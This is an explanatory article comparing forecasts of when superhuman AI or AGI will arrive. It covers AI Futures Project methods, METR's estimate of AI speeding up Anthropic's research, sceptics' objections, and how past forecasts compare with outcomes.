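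The method that uses staff estimates is similar to one the group adopted in the summer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it tracks how quickly the gain from AI doubles, where the gain is the speed-up minus one. To illustrate with invented numbers, if AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast and the gain doubled every six months, the gain would grow from 0.5 to 4 in 18 months, making the engineers five times as fast. The group had previously relied mainly on METR's time horizons, but nobody knew how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. Staff estimates measure AI's help more directly, though staff may exaggerate it.

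The last method starts from many runs of the full model, each with different assumptions, and discards those that don't match METR's estimate. In the few runs that match, AI tends to be improving very fast already. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because the runs that passed both tests had slower growth.

The six methods agree to within about a year and a half, but they are far from independent. Most rely on about a year of evidence from one company, and the most important evidence comes from a report whose supporting data is mostly not public. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were only 1.3. AI's share of it would then be about 1.24, and much of the reason for the update would disappear. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They acknowledge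 that the modelling may contain errors, but think any errors are very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

### Other forecasters and the sceptics

METR's assessment changed other people's forecasts too. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. Cotra's argument about the assessment includes a simple extrapolation, though not a date of her own. If researchers can now do a year's work in about a month, they will build better AI sooner, which will speed them up further. If this acceleration compounds, it will lead to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Whether it will compound is unresolved, as discussed in the previous section.

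The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, from October, ends its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, observes that the report never defines AGI, which will make the prediction hard to grade. The report's grading of its past predictions has been fairly strict. Of the ten for the previous year, it counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

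People inside AI companies also expect major changes soon. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. The statement asks the US government to help develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their products will soon do, but this request does not obviously serve that interest.

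The academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both neural-network pioneers, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) with colleagues including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Their co-authorship shows concern more than agreement about timing, because people can think an intelligence explosion is worth preparing for without thinking it likely.

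Sceptics dispute both the evidence and the idea. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, that Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the assessment, and that the company was about to sell shares and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to, which is a reasonable question while people still direct most of the work. The concerns about money and secrecy justify asking for better evidence, but they don't show that the estimate is wrong.

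*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of research, makes a more technical case for caution. It finds that AI systems can keep useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at producing further changes, but that existing studies do not yet show that self-improvement reliably accelerates. METR's assessment, published five weeks after the survey, would not necessarily change this conclusion, because Anthropic was also adding staff and chips. If Yann LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, faster progress on them is also a poor guide to when AGI will arrive.

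### Why the dates are so far apart

| Who | When | What they forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2012–13 | High-level machine intelligence | Even odds by 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines better at every task | Even odds by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines better in every occupation | Even odds by 2116 |
| Forecasting panel, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all non-physical occupations | 80% before 2100; about 40% by 2050 |
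| Forecasting panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; about 40% by 2047 |
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |

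Some of these forecasts are compatible. A superhuman AI researcher could exist in 2027 without meeting the panel's standard for AGI until much later if, for example, it were poor at teaching or too expensive to use in most offices. But the panel's forecast conflicts with the AI Futures Project's other forecast even after allowing for their different definitions. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is harder than beating the 90th percentile at 90% of office tasks, yet the project gives it at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the panel's answers imply only about 20% for the easier standard by 2039. The panel's conditions about cost, commercial release and agreement might add several years, but they could hardly add decades.

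The date of each survey explains more. The panel answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved in November, and before METR published its assessment. Sentinel moved its date by about three years in response to that autumn's events, and some panelists would probably have done the same. Comparisons of forecasts go out of date just as quickly. Lee's was published two days after the AI Futures Project's update but still uses the project's April forecast.

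Forecasts also depend on who answers. People who think AGI is near are more likely to make a career of forecasting it, so a specialist group may lean towards early dates. A broad panel avoids some of that bias but includes economists and policy experts who may not follow the newest models closely. Company staff have seen unreleased models and the evidence that Anthropic withheld, but they own shares, which may bias their answers.

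Disagreement about whether AI will speed up AI research has a far larger effect on the dates. Suppose AGI were 24 years away at the old pace, arriving in about 2050. If the pace doubled and stayed there, the same work would take 12 years, until about 2038. If the pace instead doubled every year, the first three years would bring two, four and eight years' worth of progress at the old pace. The remaining ten years' worth would take less than eight months, and AGI would arrive in 2030. Two forecasters who agreed on how much work was left could therefore differ by 20 years.

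They could also agree about the speed and disagree about how much work is left. If AGI needed only four more years of progress at the old pace, a pace that stayed twice as fast would bring it by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project's early dates depend on both fast progress and little remaining work. Someone who accepts METR's figures but thinks learning on the job requires several discoveries no one has made yet could still reasonably expect AGI in the 2030s or later.

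In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a set of questions about AI research, partly because some experts expect AI that improves AI to cause an explosion in capabilities. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the results. The answers give some idea of what the panel believed about acceleration, but the questions addressed it indirectly, through coding scores, hiring, company values and data centres. The published highlights contain no estimate of how much AI would speed up research.

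On a test of hard programming problems, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Anyone who agreed had little reason to expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. The median expert also expected the largest operators' data centres to grow to 92 gigawatts by 2030, about 2.6 times their 2024 capacity and within the International Energy Agency's projected range. Leading AI companies' value per employee would rise by about 40% over the same period. These forecasts describe a fast-growing industry, with little sign of an intelligence explosion. But the panelists disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected the programming score to reach at least 60% by 2030.

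The panel's later forecasts of METR's time horizon suggest the same thing. In April 2026, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a person about an hour and a half. The median expert expected the horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, almost exactly what METR's original finding that horizons double every seven months would predict. At that rate, it would reach eight hours in about September 2027. The median expert forecast 2030, so the typical expert seems to have expected a slowdown, or at least thought one quite likely. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

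### How accurate have forecasters been?

METR updated its figures on 8 May, while the panel's survey was still open. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, nearly the level that experts expected by December. The superforecasters' estimate of 3.5 hours was at least as close. Time horizons were now doubling much faster than every seven months, as METR's revised estimates from early 2026 had already suggested.

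Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares a range of forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, and Todd made the same mistake. Together with the panel's results, the comparison gives a fairly consistent picture:

| Forecast | What happened |
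|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed in December 2024: AI solves a major open mathematical problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd in August 2025: 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Median expert in late 2025: 33% on hard programming problems by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
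| Most forecasters: about 3 hours for METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours and 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Most forecasters: AI helps with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The programming result was less dramatic than it looks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five of 15 problems. A reader noted in a comment under the institute's article that the four best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but not all the same one, so together they had already solved three. GPT-5.2 added two to that total.

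The forecasting error in mathematics is harder to explain away. The survey behind the 2054 date covered more than 1,000 researchers with papers at top conferences. The panel was more optimistic in 2025. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040, though a quarter put the chance at 30% or less. Todd gave only a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such results, and Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

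Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two mistakes. First, he assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, might return to its earlier pace, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the two trends. Second, he misread benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large an improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so low scores make a benchmark look much further from being solved than it is.

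Company leaders did surprisingly well in Todd's comparison and were only a little too optimistic. Something they promised within six months typically took between six and 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much worse impression of their forecasts. By September, the website had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as wrong. They included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then.

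The two verdicts differ partly because the website only records whether a prediction came true on time. Amodei's Anthropic passed 90% in its own code by September 2026, so his prediction came true about a year late for that company and remains unproven for the rest of the industry. Musk's was still false almost a year after its deadline. The website also chooses the "loudest" predictions, and five is too few to support a general conclusion. Leaders seem to predict fairly well what their own models will do next, but they are much less reliable about when AI will surpass everyone at everything.

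*AI 2027* has done unusually well among detailed forecasts. In August, its authors judged that events had moved at 70–90% of the speed in the scenario. At that rate, a development the scenario placed in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would happen between January and November 2028. The scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In November, Lifland and colleagues added that METR's estimate put AI's contribution to the pace of research about five months ahead of the scenario. The authors graded their own forecast, and 18 months of results mostly test the early, less dramatic part of the scenario.

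The same group's model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR then reported. This shows that the model was badly wrong about the quantity that matters most to its forecasts, although another underestimate of AI might seem to strengthen the argument for early dates. Lifland and colleagues had not settled on an explanation when they published their new forecasts. Their estimates of particular months in 2027 therefore deserve much less confidence than their view that the milestone is closer than they used to think.

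Forecasters were more accurate about the economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or total output by now. Their worst errors were about mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The panel's definition of AGI covers every office occupation, including many in which checking the work is slow or impossible, so its members could have been far too pessimistic about AI proving theorems and still be roughly right about when AGI will arrive.
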